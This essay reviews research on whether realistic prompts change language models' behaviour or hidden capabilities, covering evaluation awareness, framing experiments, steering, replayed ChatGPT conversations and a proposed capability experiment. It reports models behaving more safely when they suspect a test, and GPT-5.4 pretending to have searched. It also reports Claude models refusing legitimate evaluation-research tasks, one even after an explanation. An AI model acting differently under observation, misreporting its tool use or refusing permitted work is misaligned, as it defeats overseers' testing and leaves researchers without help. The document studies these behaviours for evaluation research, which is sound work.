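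Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that Lynch's test was invalid because response lengths don't follow a normal distribution. He used a different test and found no significant difference, according to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* adds that he couldn't reproduce Lynch's result and thought the difference too small for users to notice.

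The objection about normality is fairly weak. Lynch's test compares averages, and averages of 477 responses are close to normally distributed unless a few responses are extremely long. The failure to reproduce the result matters more, if the new sample was large enough. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters, so by the formula in the previous section, a repeat would need about 140 responses for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

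Even a real difference between the two months wouldn't show that the model imitates a winter break, because Lynch compared only two months, and any two wordings may produce responses of slightly different lengths. A better test would rank all 12 months by response length, using several wordings of each date.

The date also can't explain when the complaints began, since BestHub traces them to early November. OpenAI said the change wasn't intentional, and by February 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that ChatGPT should now be less lazy (Fortune, 2024). An ordinary change to the model is at least as likely a cause as the date. A shorter program may also work just as well as a longer one.

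### The record so far

| Claim | Original result | Replication or later test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeals improve answers | +115% on BIG-Bench, using the best phrases | About +1 point in 2024; −0.1% to +2.2% in 2026 | No general gain in accuracy |
| Expert roles improve answers | Judged better 48.5% of the time | +1 point, not significant | No general gain in accuracy; overall quality not retested |
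| Step-by-step requests improve reasoning | About +36% in 2022 | No overall change in 2024 | Probably real in older models; little use in many newer ones |
| Models answer educated users more accurately | Reported on a benchmark of misconceptions | No difference on reasoning questions | Not reproduced, but the task was different |
| Giving the question twice improves answers | +2.5 to +2.9 points | Gains in both Llama 3 models, then in 47 of 70 comparisons by Leviathan and colleagues | Reproduced in models that don't reason first |
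| Politeness improves answers | Gains on some language tasks | Opposite directions in two models | No consistent effect |
| Threats improve answers | Some gains | None covered here | Cause not established |
| Tips improve answers | A social media post | Graded offers to GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 | Unsettled for current models |
| ChatGPT writes less in December | Answers 5% shorter | Arawjo found no significant difference | Not reproduced |

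## Whether realistic inputs change what models do or what they can do

Emotional appeals, expert roles and most other phrases that users recommend have done little to improve accuracy in repeat tests. Signs of real use could still change how a model behaves. Nearly every experiment on realistic inputs measures behaviour, such as how often a model refuses a harmful request, so these experiments are evidence about whether realistic inputs change what models do.

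### Real, hypothetical and graded requests

Nayan and colleagues gave one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 2,587 pairs of requests. Each pair contained the same task, presented once as real and once as hypothetical.

| Response | Real | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | 16.5% | 10.7% |
| Partial refusal | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Compliance | 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Ambiguous | 72.1% | 77.6% |

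The hypothetical framing lowered outright refusals by 5.8 points but barely changed compliance, because the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. About three quarters of all responses were ambiguous, so we can't tell whether the model became more helpful or only vaguer. The drop in refusals came with more frequent signs of evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning (3.9% of responses, against 1.7%).

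Nayan and colleagues then gave 35 models harmful requests from HarmBench in five framings. One framing said that the situation was real, and another said that a grader would assess the response. They measured compliance in two ways, with a language model as judge and with a program that looks for keywords. These are the averages over all the models:

| Framing | Compliance, model judge | Compliance, keywords |
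|---|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| Academic | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Real situation | 12.2% | 17.3% |
| Graded | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| Structured deception | 18.1% | 19.6% |

According to the judge, the "real" and "graded" sentences each lowered compliance by about 5 points. This is a problem for the simple theory that models behave better when they think they are being tested, which predicts that the two sentences would push compliance in opposite directions.

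A better explanation may be that both sentences imply that the answer matters to someone. A hypothetical framing implies that nothing will follow from the answer, and it raised compliance in a few mid-sized models, by 30 points in Qwen2-7B. Extra words alone don't explain the drop, because the academic and deceptive framings also added text and didn't lower average compliance. The most relevant comparison for the claim about authentic inputs is between "real" and "graded", whose averages differ by one point.

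Telling a model that a situation is real also differs from making the situation look real. Few users announce that their situation is real, and a model might reasonably treat the announcement as suspect. De la Fuente's trained model did not respond to a user's statement that it was deployed, but it did respond to a short notice in the style of a system message.

The result also depends heavily on how the replies were scored. Of the 140 comparisons with the original request (35 models, four framings), 21 were statistically significant under the judge and one under keyword scoring. A reply that lectures the user or changes the subject may contain none of the usual words of refusal, so a keyword program can count it as compliance. But the judge was a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and may also have made mistakes. Having people score a sample of the replies would show which method is more accurate.

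The count of 21 may be too low even if the judge was always right. The judge marked 19,775 responses, or 113 for each combination of model and framing, so a 5-point drop is about six responses. That is too few to be significant in a single model after correcting for 140 tests.

Nayan and colleagues also ran 120 harmless prompts through the same process, and the results changed by at most 0.8 points. Those prompts were identical in every condition, so this shows that the process is stable, but not how the added sentences affect ordinary requests, such as the engineer's question about the vessel.

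### Does suspecting a test cause the change?

A framing may change a model's behaviour without the model concluding anything about being tested. To find out whether suspecting a test affects behaviour, researchers often compare replies that mention a test with replies that don't. These comparisons can mislead because the same feature of a scenario can cause both the suspicion and the behaviour. For example, an absurdly tempting chance to commit fraud looks like a test and is also easy to recognise as wrong.

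These correlations can depend heavily on what kind of test the model has in mind. According to the abstract of *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described them as tests of its abilities than when it described them as tests of its boundaries. The requests that looked like tests of ability may have been milder. Still, the gap suggests that "test-like" is too broad a category, since it covers both "Question 14", which cues the model to solve a problem, and a request to sabotage a colleague's work, which cues it to be careful.

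An intervention gives better evidence of cause. Researchers can write a thought such as "this may be a test" into a model's reasoning, or delete one, and let the model continue from there. Heidari and colleagues summarise three studies that did something of this kind, with mixed results:

- Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about being evaluated lowered the rate of covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks its instructions.
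- Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that such reasoning made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests in a safety benchmark called FORTRESS.
- Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found only limited effects on the benchmark behaviour of open-weight reasoning models.

*Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a post by Aranguri and Bloom, reports that models look safer than they are when they mention being tested. According to the forum post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, it also reports that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often. If both findings hold generally, newer models will look safer in tests partly because they recognise the tests more often.

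Inserting the thought "This may be a test" could remind the model to be careful, as well as changing what it believes about its situation. A useful control would insert a warning that doesn't mention tests, such as "I should think about who could get hurt," and check whether refusals rise by the same amount.

Steering avoids this problem by changing the hidden states instead of the text, but its results are also inconsistent. In an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, steering against features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. Nayan and colleagues found the opposite in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where steering towards "deployment" made the model safer and steering towards "evaluation" made it less safe. The share of harmful requests that succeeded moved by 7.5 points,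 and random vectors had no such effect. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) also found that the effect of steering varies in size and direction between models.

A steering direction, like a probe's, may reflect differences between tests and real use other than the model's suspicion that it is being tested. For example, a feature for "fake or suspicious content" could make a model wary of a fraudulent request whether or not it suspects a test.

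Among the models Nayan and colleagues tested, those that were better at telling tests from real chats were less affected by the framing of harmful requests (a correlation of −0.79, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation hardly changed when they adjusted for model size. This also counts against the idea that detecting tests explains the framing effects. If it did, the best detectors should have changed their behaviour the most.

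Awareness of testing can change what some models do, but the direction of the change depends on the model. A change under a realistic framing doesn't show that awareness of testing was the cause.

### Replaying real conversations

Another approach is to start from inputs that are authentic in origin. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often OpenAI's new models would misbehave after release:

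1. They pick a random user message from recent conversations with an older model, keep everything up to that message and delete the rest.
2. They have the new model write the next reply.
3. A grading model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or lying about the use of tools.
4. After release, they run the same check on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

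The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before anyone on the team had seen the outcome data. These weren't entirely advance forecasts, because the team had revised the method after the model's release.

On average, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model (p = 0.66), though they were closer on 11 of the 20 categories. They did better than forecasts based on OpenAI's existing safety tests (p = 0.047), coming closer on six of nine categories. Williams and colleagues don't treat this second result as confirmed, because they had to correct an error in the safety-test forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

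Replaying conversations is more useful when behaviour changes a lot. Across three releases, 13 rates covered by both the replayed conversations and the existing tests changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the existing tests correctly predicted the direction of seven.

This advantage can't come from using real messages alone, because the existing tests also consist of real users' prompts. OpenAI had selected those prompts because they had made earlier models misbehave, whereas the replayed conversations are a random sample and so better represent what most users ask. Forecasts from recent conversations were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of real chats from 2023 and 2024.

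The largest error shows that a real message may not be enough for an accurate prediction. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", which means using a web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to have searched for something, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess.

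To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that both the model and the messages matched real use. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without these differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. In the terms used earlier, the messages were real in origin, surface and content, but their setting was simulated.

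The researchers also measured how often GPT-5.2 recognised each kind of conversation as a test. For the first column below, they asked the model to classify finished conversations. The other two columns show how often the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was in an alignment evaluation, and how often it considered there how its overseers would check its work.

| Conversations | Classified as a test | Mentions a test | Considers oversight |
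|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests of scheming and cheating | 98.9–100% | 1.2–26.8% | 61.9–76.0% |

For replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use, so the model classified at most about 14% of them as tests, compared with nearly all of the handcrafted ones. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

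These figures are good evidence that replaying real messages avoids most of the clues that let a model recognise a test. They don't show that the handcrafted tests would have produced different behaviour if they had looked real, because those tests also used different tasks. A task that offers a chance to cheat gives a model more reason to think about oversight.

Realistic simulation is harder when a model uses tools, since the simulator has to invent their output. In a separate experiment on coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, another model simulated the tools. When the simulator had no extra information, a judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could use the original session, the codebase, past tool outputs and read-only access to network services. The 49.5% rate is far above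 those for whole simulated audits in the work on Petri, but here only the last turn was simulated, and the researchers had tuned the simulator against the judge.

### Which features of a scenario matter

The AI Security Institute's case study tested four models as research assistants at an AI company, using simulated scenarios that gave them chances to sabotage safety research. A grading model flagged a few cases of sabotage, but human reviewers found that every case in a sample of these was a false alarm. The researchers warn that their tests could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

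Refusal was more common. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often declined to help with research that they described as concerning, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* also describes two refusals in the researchers' real work. Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't help format text that described the test scenarios. It also refused to edit transcripts to make models report that they were in real use, but agreed after a researcher added a file explaining why the work was important. The Opus model refused even with the explanation.

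In two cases, the model refused even though the person and the need were real. These are only anecdotes, but they show that a behaviour seen in a simulation can also occur in real use.

The task itself can make a model suspect it is being tested, as it did in the institute's sabotage scenarios. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that a plausible task matters more than a realistic scenario. This suspicion doesn't necessarily make a test misleading, because the model would probably be just as suspicious if someone really asked it to do the same strange task.

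Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, separated the features of a scenario more systematically. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users wouldn't approve of, such as hiding a message from a chief executive. They varied 12 features independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Their analysis estimates how much each feature F changes the odds of bad behaviour, where p is its probability:

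log[ p / (1 − p) ] = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

The baseline b differs between models and workplaces, and each c is the effect of one feature. A feature that doubles the odds of a behaviour would raise its rate from 5% to about 9.5%, or from 50% to about 67%.

The features with the largest effects were instructions and conflicts. Models behaved worse when the system message gave them a goal or when their goal conflicted with what people wanted, and better when it told them to avoid actions that people would disapprove of. Three other features are closer to the popular idea of authenticity:

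| Feature | Why it could make a situation seem more real | Effect on bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated content, such as ordinary emails | Real workplaces are full of it | More in Anthropic's models, less in Meta's, almost none in Google's, mixed in OpenAI's |
| Whether the action would achieve its aim | It gives the choice real consequences | Small |
| Whether people will review the action | Someone will see what the model did | Small and inconsistent |

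So adding realistic detail had no general effect, even on propensity. The small effect of consequences also gives little support to the idea that models respond strongly to real stakes. However, Järviniemi and colleagues note that they described consequences more subtly than conflicts, which often took up several paragraphs. The models may not have noticed the consequences.

Another limitation is that the researchers changed the scenarios until the models misbehaved, because they almost never did in the first versions. As with picking the best of 20 prompts, models will tend to misbehave less after almost any change to a scenario chosen this way, and a researcher could mistake that drop for the effect of the feature they removed. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their changes on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. But the finished scenarios are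 still unusual, and we don't know how well the results carry over to ordinary work.

### Accuracy on the same tasks

Few studies compare a model's accuracy on the same tasks when the text around the task (the "wrapper") is realistic and when it is test-like. In the most direct comparison, by Ahmed and colleagues, the realistic wrapper did not produce clearly better answers, although it should have if realistic inputs unlocked hidden skills. When the task was to fix code, the test-like wrapper improved the layout of the answers but not the fixes.

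The study's wrappers also differed in more than realism. The model was told to show its work in the test-like version but to give only the answer in the realistic one. This difference could hide a benefit of realism, since writing out the steps sometimes helps, or a benefit of test-like wording, if the longer answers left more room for mistakes. The study covers one fairly small model, so it can't settle the question for others.

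In another scenario, Ahmed and colleagues changed what the prompt praised. Praising caution modestly improved accuracy when the model reasoned at length, and it reduced confident wrong answers. Praising competence led to shorter, riskier answers. The engineer's "I'm scared of getting this wrong" might help in the same way as praising caution, since it also encourages care, though a test item could just as easily be written to do so.

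The results from *RealSWE* and from Zhao and colleagues' fearful openings also give little reason to expect a gain. A model can also score higher because it recognises a test, for example if it takes more care.

Changes in propensity can look like changes in capability because most benchmarks count a refusal as a wrong answer. Suppose a model gets 60% of vessel questions right when it tries, whatever the wrapper. It declines to answer 15% of the test items, perhaps advising the reader to consult a specialist, but only 5% of the engineer's messages:

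score on test items = 0.85 × 60% = 51%

score on engineer's messages = 0.95 × 60% = 57%

The model scores six points higher on the engineer's messages, although it is no better at the calculations. Reporting refusals separately would show this. Scoring only the questions the model attempted is less reliable, because the model may decline the hardest ones.

Unreadable answers can have an even larger effect. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model scored close to random guessing when the wrapper required a strict data format, but above 75% on the same seven tasks with a different structured wrapper. The marking software often couldn't read the replies given under the strict wrapper. If test-like prompts require such formats and realistic ones don't, a researcher could easily mistake the resulting difference in scores for evidence of a hidden capability.

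### The missing experiment

A direct test of the unlocking claim would follow the earlier steps for a fair test and put the same problems in many pairs of matched wrappers. Both wrappers in a pair would ask for the same amount of reasoning and the same form of answer, unlike the wrappers Ahmed and colleagues used.

Using many pairs is important because the result can depend heavily on which pair is used. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes 36 pairs of test-like and realistic wrappers around identical tasks. For each pair, the researchers measured how a model's hidden states separate the two wrappers, and checked whether this measure rose or fell with model size. The correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across pairs. Accuracy can also depend on wording. *FramingQA* (2026) tested open models on tasks that included law, medicine and finance questions, and found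 that a model could answer correctly under one phrasing of a framing and fail under another phrasing of the same framing.

Comparing the two wrappers within each pair removes the factor of 2 from the earlier formula for the number of prompts. If the gain from the realistic wrapper has a standard deviation of 4 points between pairs, about 32 pairs are needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 2 points. The problems should be ones the model solves about half the time, so that its score can rise or fall.

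An average gain would support only the claim that realistic wrappers help. To show that they unlock a hidden capability, the researcher also needs problems that the model reliably fails under test-like wrappers. If the model fails a problem in all 300 independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its chance of success is below about 1% (3 / 300). The model would then have to solve those same problems most of the time under realistic wrappers.

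Some problems will be on the list of failures only by chance, and those will look easier in any second test. The researcher should therefore rerun the test-like wrappers alongside the realistic ones and compare only the new results.

The experiment should include strong recent models, which are better at recognising tests. It should also cover skills that a model might have a reason to hide, such as those developers consider dangerous.

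If realistic wrappers raised the scores, the researcher could help explain why by adding a condition in which the test-like wrappers also ask the model to try as hard as it can. If this closed the gap in scores, the model would have had the skill under both kinds of input, and the realistic wrappers would only have made it more likely to use that skill.
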